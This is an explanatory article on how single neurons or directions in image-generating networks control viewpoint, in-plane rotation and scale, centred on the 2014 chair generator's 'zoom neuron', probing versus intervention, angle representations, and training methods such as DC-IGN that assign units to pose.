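# Neurons that control viewpoint, rotation and scale in image generators, and the generation of unseen variations

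## What does it mean for a neuron to control viewpoint, rotation or scale?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The list may be a description (which chair, from what angle, how large) or a random code whose entries have no assigned meaning. The network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and each of these is a neuron, or unit. If someone raises one unit by hand and leaves the others alone, the picture often changes in a way that is hard to name, but occasionally the object simply grows, tilts or moves up the frame. Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks*, reported units with these simple effects in a generator of chairs. People can use such units to adjust the picture, and the units are also relevant to an older question, whether a generator has separated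 an object from its pose or has only stored a large number of pictures.

### From a short vector to a picture

A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.666. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit's activation is also 0.666. The activation changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

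In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every number in the previous layer. Convolutional generators usually begin with a few such layers, which expand the short input vector into a long one. In the chair generator, the last of these layers outputs 16,384 numbers, which the network rearranges into a coarse grid of 8 by 8 positions with 256 numbers at each. Upsampling then doubles the grid's height and width. This generator does so by replacing each number with a two-by-two block that has the number in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Convolution then fills in the zeros by sliding a filter, a small window of weights, across the grid and computing a weighted sum at each position. Four doublings enlarge the grid from 8 to 128 positions a side, and the last layer outputs a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel.

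Each filter produces a grid known as a channel or feature map. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole map and others for a single position in it. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions of pose, with "unit" for one position in one channel and "channel" for the whole grid, because they can affect very different amounts of the image. One position in the 8 by 8 grid corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide in the finished image, plus a margin added by the filters, so no unit there can enlarge a whole chair. A unit in a fully connected layer has no position and can influence every pixel, so the early layers are the natural place to look for a single number that zooms or turns the object. In the convolutional layers, the candidates are whole channels or groups of them.

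### Three things that can happen to a chair

Suppose someone photographs a chair from the front and slightly above. Turning the print on the table is an in-plane rotation, and printing it larger is a change of scale. Walking around the chair and taking a second photograph is a change of viewpoint. Two angles describe the viewpoint. Azimuth is the camera's angle around the chair, and elevation is its angle above the chair.

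Rotation and scaling follow simple formulas that don't depend on what the picture shows. With the origin at the centre of the picture, rotation by an angle θ moves the point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), and enlargement by a factor s moves it to (sx, sy). These formulas work equally well on a chair, a car or a page of text. Almost every pixel of the new picture has a source in the old one, except for strips of background that enter the frame and the fine detail that a strong enlargement would need.

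A new viewpoint has no such formula. How far a point moves depends on its distance from the camera, so an object's front and back legs shift by different amounts, and some surfaces appear or disappear. *Transformation-Grounded Image Generation Network for Novel 3D View Synthesis* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2017) handles these changes with a network in two parts. One part moves the pixels that stay visible and masks out those that don't, and the other generates the surfaces that come into view. Sometimes more than half of the new view is absent from the input picture. Mirror symmetry helps with the hidden side of a car, which usually resembles the visible side, but not with the back of a chair photographed from the front. *ORCA* (Jakubowska, Zięba and Spurek, 2026) still describes producing a new view from one image as fundamentally ambiguous, but adds that many of the gaps are slivers near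 the edges of objects, which a method can fill from what it has already reconstructed.

These systems start from a photograph, whereas a generator that starts from a code must draw everything, including the back of a chair, from the code and its weights. A viewpoint unit in such a generator would therefore have to do much more than a zoom unit, because raising it must bring up new surfaces that fit the particular chair. Authors use "rotation" both for rotating the picture within its plane and for turning the object, but evidence that a unit does the first is not evidence that it does the second. *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks* (Worrall, Garbin and colleagues, 2017) calls the second "out-of-plane rotation" and names inferring hidden surfaces as a key difficulty in turning a face.

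### Encoding and control

In a hypothetical generator that draws chairs at azimuths from 0 to 90 degrees, unit A in a middle layer always has an activation equal to the azimuth divided by 100, so it is 0.3 for a chair at 30 degrees and 0.6 for one at 60. A probe, which is a simple predictor trained to read a property from activations, recovers the azimuth from unit A without error. But if an experimenter requests a chair at 30 degrees and changes unit A's activation from 0.3 to 0.6 during the computation, the image stays the same, because every weight leading out of unit A is zero. The image depends on other units, which carry the same angle forward through nonzero weights.

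Unit A encodes azimuth but does not control it. A unit encodes a property if the property can be read from its activation, and controls the property if changing the activation changes the property in the output. Weights of exactly zero are an extreme case. A unit can also encode the angle without controlling it because later layers take the angle from elsewhere, or because its outgoing weights affect only the colour of the seat. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds two reasons why an accurate probe proves little about whether the network uses a property: the probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

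Real networks show the mismatch in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and represents each patch with a vector of activations called a token. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, then copied tokens from the computation for one picture into the computation for another. In the middle layers, replacing an object's token with its counterpart from a two-object picture changed the answer from one to two, even though probes read the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the tokens had no effect. This network recognises pictures rather than generating them, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the results preliminary. But Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*,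 found a similar gap in the image generator PixArt-α, and could read the camera's direction from the activations but could not turn the generated view by editing them.

A probe can find candidate neurons, but only an intervention can show that a neuron controls a property. A neuron that does control one may still be entangled, meaning that it changes several properties at once. If increasing a neuron's activation enlarges the chair and also darkens it, the neuron controls scale, but nobody can use it to change size alone.

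### One unit, or many moved together

A network doesn't necessarily have a separate unit for each property. Suppose raising unit P turns the chair and widens its seat, while raising unit Q turns the chair and narrows its seat. Neither unit is a good viewpoint control by itself, but raising both by the right amounts cancels the changes in width, so the chair only turns. This combination is a direction, which is a list of weights d with one weight for each unit in the layer. The experimenter replaces the activations h with h + αd and varies the number α. A single unit is the special case where d is 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

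In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) looked for directions in networks that recognise objects. They rendered many chairs from many azimuths and averaged a whole layer's activations over all chairs at each azimuth, which left only what varied with the angle. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. This procedure does not favour directions that coincide with a single unit.

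Even if raising each unit in a layer one at a time never turns a chair, the layer may still contain a direction, combining several units, that does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that activating single neurons gives only a rough idea of how a network operates, because its operation combines many neurons. Positive results also need care, because a layer with a thousand units has a thousand single-unit directions and infinitely many mixed ones, and a procedure that fits a direction to labelled pictures will return one whether or not the network uses it. Like unit A, a fitted direction has not been shown to control anything until someone moves along it and checks how the picture changes.

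### Why an angle takes two numbers

A chair at azimuth 0 looks almost identical to one at azimuth 359, but in degrees the two angles are nearly as far apart as they can be. The usual remedy is to give the network the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Zero degrees becomes (1, 0), 359 degrees becomes (0.9998, −0.0175), and the distance between them is about 0.017. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore fed azimuth and elevation to their generator in this form.

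Neither the sine nor the cosine alone is enough to identify an angle. The sines of 30 and 150 degrees are both 0.5, for example, and only the cosines (0.87 and −0.87) distinguish them. No other single number that changes smoothly around the circle would work either. It has to return to its starting value, so it must both rise and fall, and it takes every value between its lowest and highest at least twice.

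*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) defines a representation as a map g from rotations to numbers and a map f back again, with f(g(x)) = x for every rotation x. The representation is continuous if g is. For rotations in a plane, a single angle is not continuous because it jumps between 360 and 0 degrees, but the cosine and sine of the angle together are. The paper shows that a continuous representation of all 3D rotations needs at least five numbers, and that five are enough. In a test where networks only had to reproduce 3D rotations, discontinuous representations gave mean errors as much as 6 to 14 times higher than continuous ones, with errors above 170 degrees at some angles even after training had converged.

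A single unit cannot encode azimuth over a full turn. Suppose a generator of chair images receives azimuth as a cosine and a sine. Every ordinary unit inside it is a continuous function of those two inputs, so its activation cannot rise steadily through the whole turn and then drop from its highest value to its lowest as the chair moves the last degree back to its starting point. A steep fall could approximate that drop, but within that narrow band the unit would run through the activations that belong to all the other views. A unit's activation can rise steadily over part of the circle, such as from one profile of the chair to the other. To cover the whole circle, the network needs at least two units, such as one for the cosine and one for the sine, or a larger set in which each unit is active for a narrow band of azimuths.

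The obstacle applies to converting an angle into a single number, but a single input can still control rotation. An input that runs from 0 to 1 can turn a chair through a full circle if 0 and 1 produce the same picture. That picture then has two codes, and continuing the rotation past 1 requires jumping back to 0.

Scale raises none of these difficulties. Worrall and colleagues divide transformations into those whose values form a circle, such as rotation, and those whose values form an interval, such as scaling and stretching. Sizes run from small to large without repeating, so a single unit can represent them all if its activation rises with size. Elevation, from directly below to directly above, is also an interval. On geometry alone, a unit for zoom or for a tilt of a few degrees is much less surprising than a unit for azimuth would be.

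### What counts as unseen

Claims that a generator produces views absent from its training data can mean different things. Suppose the training pictures show chairs at elevations of 10, 20 and 30 degrees. Generating a chair at 15 degrees requires interpolation, to a value between trained values, while generating one at 60 degrees requires extrapolation, to a value outside their range. If the pictures instead show stools from every side but armchairs only from the front, an armchair from behind is a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar view. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same division and calls the last kind composition, but *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) classes unseen combinations of shifts as extrapolation.

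Interpolation and extrapolation are harder to tell apart for azimuth, because its angles form a circle. If the training pictures cover only the front half of a turn, a rear view lies outside their range, but it also lies in the wide gap between the left and right profiles. The width of that gap is more informative than whether the rear view is called interpolation or extrapolation.

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks, using 17 approaches, to predict properties such as size and position from pictures. The networks generally performed worse on interpolation, composition and extrapolation than on a random selection of withheld pictures, although they performed well on interpolation and composition in one dataset of simple coloured shapes. When extrapolating, they consistently erred towards the average of the training values, so a network trained on small and medium objects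 tends to underestimate the size of a large one.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested small networks that generate pictures instead of taking them as input. The networks had to draw one blurred dot at given coordinates x and y, which entered through separate units. The training data covered every x and every y but left out the pairs in a central region. Given a pair from that region, the networks drew several dots, overlaying training pictures that shared one coordinate with the requested pair. In follow-up experiments with rotated handwritten digits, the same overlaying appeared when networks had to interpolate or extrapolate along a single property. Giving each property its own units, even by hand, does not guarantee that the rest of the network can combine the properties in new ways.

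A claim about "unseen" views also needs to specify which model was not trained on them. Ding tested probes on camera positions outside the range used to fit them. These positions were new to the probes, but the pretrained networks underneath may well have had similar views in their training data. An experimenter who trains a generator only on rendered chairs has a full list of the views it received, but it is much harder to establish that any particular view was missing from a vast collection of photographs.

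## How were neurons for rotation and zoom found in a generator of chairs?

Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and Brox (2014), in *Learning to Generate Chairs with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to draw a requested chair from a requested angle. To get a rough idea of what its layers contained, they switched on randomly chosen units one at a time and looked at the resulting pictures. One unit produced an enlarged chair. Their supplement showed eight more units with similarly simple effects, including two that rotate the picture. An extended version, published in a journal in April 2017 with Maxim Tatarchenko as a fourth author, adds tables and cars but gives the same account of these units.

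### What the network received

The network takes three lists of numbers. The first has one entry for each of 809 chairs, with a one for the requested chair and zeros elsewhere. The second gives the camera's azimuth and elevation, each as a sine and a cosine. The third specifies artificial transformations of the picture: in-plane rotation, translation (a shift within the frame), zoom, horizontal or vertical stretching, and changes of hue, saturation and brightness.

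The training pictures came from a public collection of 1,393 3D chair models, each rendered from 62 viewpoints (31 azimuths about 11 degrees apart, each at elevations of 20 and 30 degrees). Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed near-duplicates, poor-quality models and those that differed only in colour, which left 809 chairs and about 50,000 pictures. The camera was always upright and at a fixed distance, and they cropped every render to leave a small border around the chair. The renders therefore varied a lot in viewpoint, but had no in-plane rotation and no deliberate variation in size.

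The network received rotation and zoom values only through the third list. For each training example, the training procedure picked random transformation values, applied them to the render, and gave the same values to the network as input. Rotations went up to 12 degrees in either direction, and zoom ranged from 100 to 135 per cent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this to make the training data more varied and reduce overfitting, not to produce units for particular transformations.

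The network outputs a colour picture and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the chair. Training minimises the sum, over all examples, of

10 ‖û − T(x·s)‖² + ‖ŝ − T(s)‖²

where x is the render, s is its mask, T is the transformation specified in the third list, and û and ŝ are the picture and mask that the network produces. Multiplying x by s removes the background. If the network draws a chair slightly too large or at the wrong tilt, the error grows at every pixel where the outline is out of place. But nothing in this formula rewards the network for keeping zoom and rotation in separate units.

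Five fully connected layers, FC1 to FC5, come before the convolutional ones.

| Layer | Number of units | Input |
|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 512 in each of three streams | one of the three lists |
| FC2 | 512 in each of three streams | FC1 of the same stream |
| FC3 | 1,024 | all three FC2 streams |
| FC4 | 1,024 | FC3 |
| FC5 | 16,384 for the colours, about 8,000 for the mask | FC4 |

The network processes the chair, camera and transformation inputs separately until FC3, and from that layer on, any unit can depend on all three. FC4 is the last layer whose units have no position in the picture. Both the colours and the mask depend on it, so changing one FC4 unit can enlarge the chair in both the picture and the mask. The connections from FC4 to FC5 contain about 24 million of the network's 32 million weights.

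The network that draws pictures of 128 by 128 pixels did not learn when trained from scratch, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained a version for 64 by 64 pixels and copied its weights, except those of the last two layers, into the larger network. The zoom unit's incoming weights were among those copied, so the unit may have formed in the smaller network.

### Activating one unit at a time

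In the simplest form of the experiment, the experimenter sets a whole layer to zero, gives one unit in it a positive activation, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Anything in the picture that was absent when the whole layer was at zero must come from that unit.

In FC1 and FC2, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this only in the stream for chair identity and kept the camera and transformation inputs fixed. Every picture looked like a chair, but the pictures hardly differed. The most visible difference was whether the chair had arms.

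In *Supplementary Material for "Learning to Generate Chairs with Convolutional Neural Networks"*, they set the same FC1 units to values from 2 to 25, having used 10 for the first pictures. Larger values changed the chair more, but the largest produced shapes that no longer resembled chairs. When they varied two units together between 0 and 9, the picture combined the effects of both. They also activated random groups of 2 to 200 units. Larger groups gave more varied chairs, while smaller groups gave squarer ones that looked more like armchairs.

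In a reverse test, also in the supplement, Dosovitskiy and colleagues started from the FC1 activations of a real chair and set the weakest active units to zero. Removing up to half of the active units made practically no difference. At 75 per cent the chairs were slightly deformed, and from 90 per cent they were badly distorted. They conclude that FC1 is distributed and reasonably robust, meaning that a chair's identity is spread over many units and is preserved when some are removed. The result at 50 per cent would have been stronger evidence for this if they had removed random units, because the weakest units are the ones most likely to contribute little. Still, this test and the small effects of single units make FC1 an unlikely place to find a single unit that controls a property of the chair.

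Units in FC3 and FC4 receive information about camera and transformation as well as identity, so the experiment no longer held the viewpoint fixed. The pictures from these layers still resembled chairs but were much less realistic. One of the FC4 pictures showed an enlarged chair, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues called the unit that produced it the "zoom neuron".

The network never has 1,023 units of a layer at zero when it draws a chair normally, so an effect seen in that state may not carry over. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore ran the network on a real chair and raised only this unit's activation, leaving the rest of FC4 unchanged. The chair grew as the activation increased. This is the important result because it shows that the unit controls scale under close to normal conditions.

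Single units in the later layers did not have this effect. A unit in FC5 or in the first convolutional layer produced a blurry cloud, and units nearer the output produced short edges. The cloud from an FC5 unit fit in a square of 57 by 57 pixels, about half the size of a chair.

### The nine units

The supplement shows one FC4 unit per row, with its activation increasing from left to right on a real chair. The nine effects are:

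- shifting the chair upwards
- zooming in
- stretching it horizontally
- stretching it vertically
- rotating it counter-clockwise
- rotating it clockwise
- increasing the colour saturation
- decreasing the colour saturation
- turning the chair violet

Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that FC4 has a separate unit for "more or less every" transformation used in training. The nine units listed are only examples, so we can't tell from them which others exist. For instance, the list includes no unit for brightness or for a downward or sideways shift, although brightness and translation were both inputs.

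All of the evidence is pictures. Neither the conference paper nor the supplement gives how many degrees a chair turns for a given increase in activation, or how many chairs the effect was checked on. They also don't measure side effects, so the units could still be slightly entangled.

It is also unclear how they chose the units. They say the FC4 pictures in the conference paper come from randomly selected units. If only one of FC4's 1,024 units controlled zoom, a single row of random pictures would be unlikely to include it, so either several units enlarge the chair or the row was not purely random. The supplement doesn't explain how they found the other eight units or compare their effects with those of typical FC4 units.

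Raising the zoom unit enlarges the chair, so the unit controls scale. But when someone requests a larger chair through the transformation input, the zoom unit may rise alone or with hundreds of others. Plotting its activation against the requested zoom would show whether it also encodes scale, and setting it to zero while requesting a zoom of 135 per cent would show how much the network depends on it. Neither the conference paper nor the supplement reports these measurements, but they are feasible because Dosovitskiy put the trained model, a demonstration and the training data on his page at the University of Freiburg.

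### How one number can enlarge a whole chair

Only one matrix of weights lies between an FC4 unit and the first grid of the picture. For the colour stream,

FC5 = ReLU(W·FC4 + b)

where FC4 is a list of 1,024 activations, W has 16,384 rows and 1,024 columns, and b is a list of 16,384 constants. Each column of W contains the weights that lead out of one FC4 unit. If the experimenter raises unit j by an amount d, the sum inside the brackets changes by d times column j. Since FC5 forms a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 256 channels, column j is itself a pattern of that shape, and raising the unit adds more of this pattern.

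The pattern is the same for every chair. It seems puzzling that adding it can enlarge both an armchair and a stool, because the two images change in different places when enlarged.

The ReLU may explain this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one FC5 unit draws a chair leg at its normal position, and another draws the same leg slightly further out, where it belongs in an enlarged chair. For a chair with such a leg, the FC4 units other than the zoom unit contribute a total of 1.0 to the first unit's input and −0.2 to the second's. The zoom unit has a weight of −0.5 to the first unit and 0.5 to the second.

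| Increase in the zoom unit | Leg at normal position | Leg further out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

As the zoom unit rises, the leg fades at its old position and appears at the new one. In a chair that has no leg there, the rest of FC4 gives both units a sum of −2. Raising the zoom unit by 2 changes these sums to −3 and −1, and ReLU turns both into zero. The same weights move a leg in the first chair but add nothing to the second, because a unit becomes active only if the other FC4 units have already brought it close to its threshold.

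Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached a similar interpretation without such an example. They were very surprised that the network applies spatial transformations as late as FC5. They suggested that FC4 already contains all the potential transformed versions of the chair, and that a transformation unit only gives more weight to the activations that belong to the required version. The formula supports part of this, because column j doesn't depend on the chair, so everything specific to one chair in the enlarged picture must come from the other FC4 units.

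FC4 doesn't need to hold a complete set of enlarged and rotated chairs for this, because the convolutional layers also contribute to these changes. In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues set all of a chair's FC5 grid to zero except a central region, which they widened from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 positions. The picture was sharp where many neighbouring units were active and blurry at the edges. At one step the legs ended abruptly, and they appeared once the region grew. The researchers took this as a sign that neighbouring activations suppress each other in a strongly non-linear way. A transformation unit that slightly changes the balance between neighbours could therefore affect the finished picture more than it affects FC5.

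The transformations in the training data were also quite small. A zoom of 135 per cent moves a point 47 pixels from the centre to the edge of the frame, 64 pixels from the centre, and a rotation of 12 degrees moves a point at that edge by about 13 pixels. Each position in the FC5 grid corresponds to 16 pixels, so even the largest rotations and zooms move most parts of the chair by no more than about one position. Much of the change therefore has to take place in the 256 channels at each position.

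The network handled extreme changes of colour easily but had some trouble with large spatial transformations, especially translations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to the architecture. The transformation inputs affect only the fully connected layers, so the network has to learn a separate template for each position instead of sliding one template across the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that letting the inputs move, rotate or enlarge the convolutional feature maps directly might work better.

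Later work on a different kind of generator also suggests that the first grid is a natural place for such changes. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) examined BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The paper proposes that shifting or enlarging the first layer's output, a grid of only 4 by 4 positions in one version of BigGAN, has much the same effect as shifting or enlarging the finished picture. The later layers can then adjust the details. FC5 is likewise the first layer with positions in the chair generator. However, the GAN method moves whatever is already in the grid, whereas the chair generator's zoom unit adds a fixed pattern to it.

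### What the weight patterns look like

In the supplement, Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed the outgoing weights of the nine units as 8 by 8 pictures, one for each channel. Colour units and spatial units affected different sets of channels. A colour unit's weights were roughly constant across the grid, while a spatial unit's weights often differed between two halves of it.

Simple geometry would explain this. Making a chair more saturated requires the same change everywhere. A small counter-clockwise rotation raises everything to the right of the centre and lowers everything to the left, so a channel that helps to move edges upwards would need positive weights in one half and negative weights in the other. Horizontal stretching likewise moves the left half further left and the right half further right. A pure upward shift moves every point by the same amount, so by this argument a unit that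 shifts the chair upwards would not need different weights in the two halves.

The patterns are useful evidence because they are in the weights themselves and don't depend on anyone's impression of a generated chair. But they are selective, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed only the most interesting and interpretable of the 256 channels, although they used the same channels for all nine units. They didn't report how many of the other channels follow the same rule.

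### Why clockwise and counter-clockwise rotation might need separate units

The list has two units for rotation and one for zoom. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the fact that a ReLU unit cannot have a negative activation may be enough to explain it. The numbers below are illustrative and were not measured from their network.

Let r be the requested rotation in degrees, with counter-clockwise rotation positive. Suppose that drawing the rotated chair requires adding 0.1 × r to the sum of some FC5 unit. A single FC4 unit with the activation ReLU(r) and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds the right amount for counter-clockwise rotation. But its activation is zero for every clockwise angle, so the network would draw the same chair for −8 degrees as for 0. A second unit with the activation ReLU(−r) and an outgoing weight of −0.1 adds the required 0.1 × r for clockwise angles.

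| Requested rotation r | ReLU(r), weight 0.1 | ReLU(−r), weight −0.1 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 8 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The original number is the difference between the two activations, r = ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r). *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same identity to split a layer of positive and negative values into two non-negative layers.

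The other effects mostly fit this pattern. Saturation, which can go up or down, has two units. Zoom in the training data ranged from 100 to 135 per cent, so it only enlarged the chair, and one unit that rises from zero is enough. Hue is usually measured around a circle, like azimuth, and a unit that turns the chair violet would cover one part of that circle.

In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) found such pairs in AlexNet, a network trained to recognise objects rather than generate them. In its first convolutional layer, nearly every filter had a partner with almost opposite weights. They argued that the network learns both because ReLU erases negative responses. When they replaced ReLU with a function that outputs the positive and negative parts of each response separately, the pairs no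 longer formed, which supports their explanation. But the pairing was strongest in the first layer and faded in deeper ones, so the finding isn't direct evidence about FC4.

A single unit could also represent rotation in both directions. Its activation could be r + 12, which never falls below zero for rotations r between −12 and 12 degrees, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Raising the activation would rotate the chair counter-clockwise, and lowering it would rotate the chair clockwise. The supplement's pictures show only increases in activation, so they don't rule out that either of the two rotation units works this way.

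However, the single unit is more active on average. If all rotations between −12 and 12 degrees are equally common, its mean squared activation is 192, while the squared activations of the pair add up to 48 on average. Training that favors small activations would therefore tend to produce the pair.

A related argument might explain why rotation and zoom don't share a unit. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that must keep their activations non-negative and both their activations and weights small. Suppose two independent properties, e₁ and e₂, each vary between −1 and 1. A unit that responds to e₁ alone can fall to −1, so it needs a constant of 1 added to stay non-negative. A unit that mixes them as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ varies just as much overall but can fall to −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4 and is more active on average.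 Activity is therefore lowest when each unit responds to only one property.

Whittington and colleagues proved this for units whose activations are linear functions of the properties, a condition they added to their more general theorem in a later correction. They also trained small networks on six independent properties, and the units separated only when all the constraints were applied. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues later showed, in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), that separation depends on whether the combinations of properties that occur are spread widely enough over the possible range, and that the properties need not be statistically independent.

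The chair generator meets some of these conditions. ReLU rules out negative activations, and the random transformation values probably covered a wide range of combinations. But the published training formula has no term that penalises large activations or weights, and removing that penalty from the small networks of Whittington and colleagues led to mixed units. The theory is a plausible explanation for the chair generator's units, and testing it would require training the generator with and without such a penalty.

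### What the supplied labels explain

The third input list gave the network rotation and zoom as numbers, already separate from each other and from the identity of the chair, so the network did not have to discover them. Changing the zoom entry in that list is enough to make a chair larger. The zoom unit in FC4 carries this supplied label forward. It shows that a label can stay concentrated in one unit after two layers that could have mixed it with everything else, but it is not evidence that a network would form such a unit from pictures alone.

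The supplied labels don't fully explain these units, though. The network received the camera's azimuth and elevation in the same way, but none of the nine units changes the viewpoint. The two rotation units only turn the picture within its plane.

There are several possible reasons. A full turn in azimuth needs at least two units, as explained earlier, and each would have a less obvious effect than a zoom. Elevation took only two values, 10 degrees apart, so a unit for it would have had a small effect, easy to miss in a row of pictures. The mechanism that works for zoom would also have to do much more to change the viewpoint, because FC4 would have to supply all the newly visible surfaces for one added pattern to select.

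It is also possible that viewpoint units exist but Dosovitskiy and colleagues didn't include them, since they presented the nine as examples. Either way, the network turns the chair when the camera input changes, and it can draw some views of a chair that were missing from its training data. The viewpoint must therefore pass through FC4 in some form, perhaps spread over many units that change together.

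## Can a generator be trained so that chosen units carry viewpoint?

Other researchers chose which units should hold the viewpoint before training, instead of searching for such units in a finished network. They set up the training so that the network produced correct pictures only if the chosen units held the viewpoint.

The idea goes back to autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and then redraw the picture from the code. In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) divided such a network into small groups of units called capsules. Each capsule takes the picture and outputs three numbers: a probability p that some feature is present, and two coordinates x and y. The network then adds a requested shift (Δx, Δy) to the coordinates, and the capsule draws its feature from x + Δx and y + Δy, with a strength proportional to p. Each training example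 is a picture, a shift and the shifted picture. Nobody specifies what the feature is or where it lies, but adding Δx to x draws the feature in the right place only if x is the feature's horizontal position, measured from some origin. After training 30 capsules on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues moved the digits by three pixels and found that x changed by the right amount, except near the edge of the range a capsule could represent.

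For other transformations, they replaced x and y with a 3 by 3 matrix, which the network multiplies by the matrix of the known transformation. In a preliminary experiment, 900 capsules learned to redraw stereo pictures of cars from new viewpoints, even for car models absent from the training data. *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton and Frosst, 2018) later gave each capsule a 4 by 4 matrix for the relation between its feature and the viewer. In these networks every feature has its own pose, so the viewpoint of one car is spread over hundreds of matrices.

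### One unit for the turn of a head

Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, wanted a single number for the whole object, as in a computer graphics program. Their network, DC-IGN, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture of 150 by 150 pixels into a mean and a variance for each of 200 code units, and its decoder redraws the picture from values sampled accordingly. Training minimises

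−log P(x|z) + KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z))

where x is the picture and z is the code. The first term grows as the redrawn picture departs from the original, and the second penalises codes whose distribution Q strays from a fixed distribution P.

Nothing in this formula assigns a meaning to any unit. Kulkarni and colleagues did that through the order in which they presented the pictures. They reserved unit z₁ for the azimuth of a face, z₂ for its elevation, z₃ for the azimuth of the light, and z₄ to z₂₀₀ for everything else, such as shape and texture. Because they rendered the faces from a 3D model, they could produce mini-batches (small sets of pictures that the network processes together) of 20 faces in which only one of these factors varied. One training step then runs as follows:

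1. Choose a factor at random, for example azimuth, and a mini-batch in which only azimuth varies.
2. Run the encoder on every picture in it.
3. Replace the output of every unit except z₁ with that unit's average over the mini-batch. Kulkarni and colleagues call this clamping.
4. Let the decoder redraw each picture from the altered code, and compute the error.
5. Send the gradient of this error back to z₁ unchanged. For each clamped unit, use instead the difference between its own output and its average, multiplied by about 1/100.
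6. Adjust the encoder's weights with these gradients.

A gradient is the rate at which an error changes as some number rises, and training moves the number the opposite way.

Here is a mini-batch of four pictures of one face, with invented numbers and only one unit, z₄, for shape. The example omits the sampling.

| True azimuth | z₁ (azimuth) | z₂ (elevation) | z₃ (light) | z₄ (shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
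| −30° | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −10° | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 10° | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 30° | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Average | not used | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The decoder receives (−0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 1.3) for the first picture and (1.1, 0.3, 0.4, 1.3) for the last. The four codes differ only in z₁. If the encoder gave all four pictures the same z₁, the decoder would produce the same image four times, and the image with the lowest error would be a blurred average of the four views. To reduce the error further, the encoder must give different angles different values of z₁, and the decoder must use z₁ to turn the face.

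Clamping keeps the decoder from using z₄ for the angle, but the encoder's z₄ can still drift with the angle, as it does in the table. After training, when nothing is clamped, the same face would then get a different shape when seen from each side. The altered gradient corrects this. For the first picture it is 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, or −0.003 after scaling, so training raises z₄ slightly towards 1.3. For the last picture it is 0.003, so training lowers z₄. The gradient is scaled by 1/100 because at full strength this correction can overwhelm the goal of redrawing the picture.

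In a mini-batch of different faces under the same conditions, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are clamped instead, and the other 197 units are free. These units have to encode much more, so Kulkarni and colleagues used about ten such mini-batches for every one that varied azimuth, elevation or light.

The network never receives an angle, but training it requires someone to know which pictures differ only in azimuth. That is easy to arrange with a 3D model and hard with a collection of photographs.

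### The jump at zero degrees

The procedure does not require z₁ to be proportional to azimuth, or even to rise with it, because any arrangement that gives each view its own value would let the decoder redraw the pictures. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore plotted the encoder's output against the true angle for randomly selected test pictures. They describe the relation for pose and light as smooth and linear, but the plot for azimuth has a break at 0 degrees, where the face looks straight ahead. They suggest that the network learned a kind of switch that handles the left and right sides separately. In his thesis on the same network, *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, Whitney (2016) connects the switch to the mirror symmetry of the face.

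Two faces at −1 and 1 degrees look almost the same, but they receive quite different values of z₁ because they lie on opposite sides of the break. The break was avoidable, since the faces turn only from one profile to the other and not through a full circle, but an arrangement with a break served the training goal well enough.

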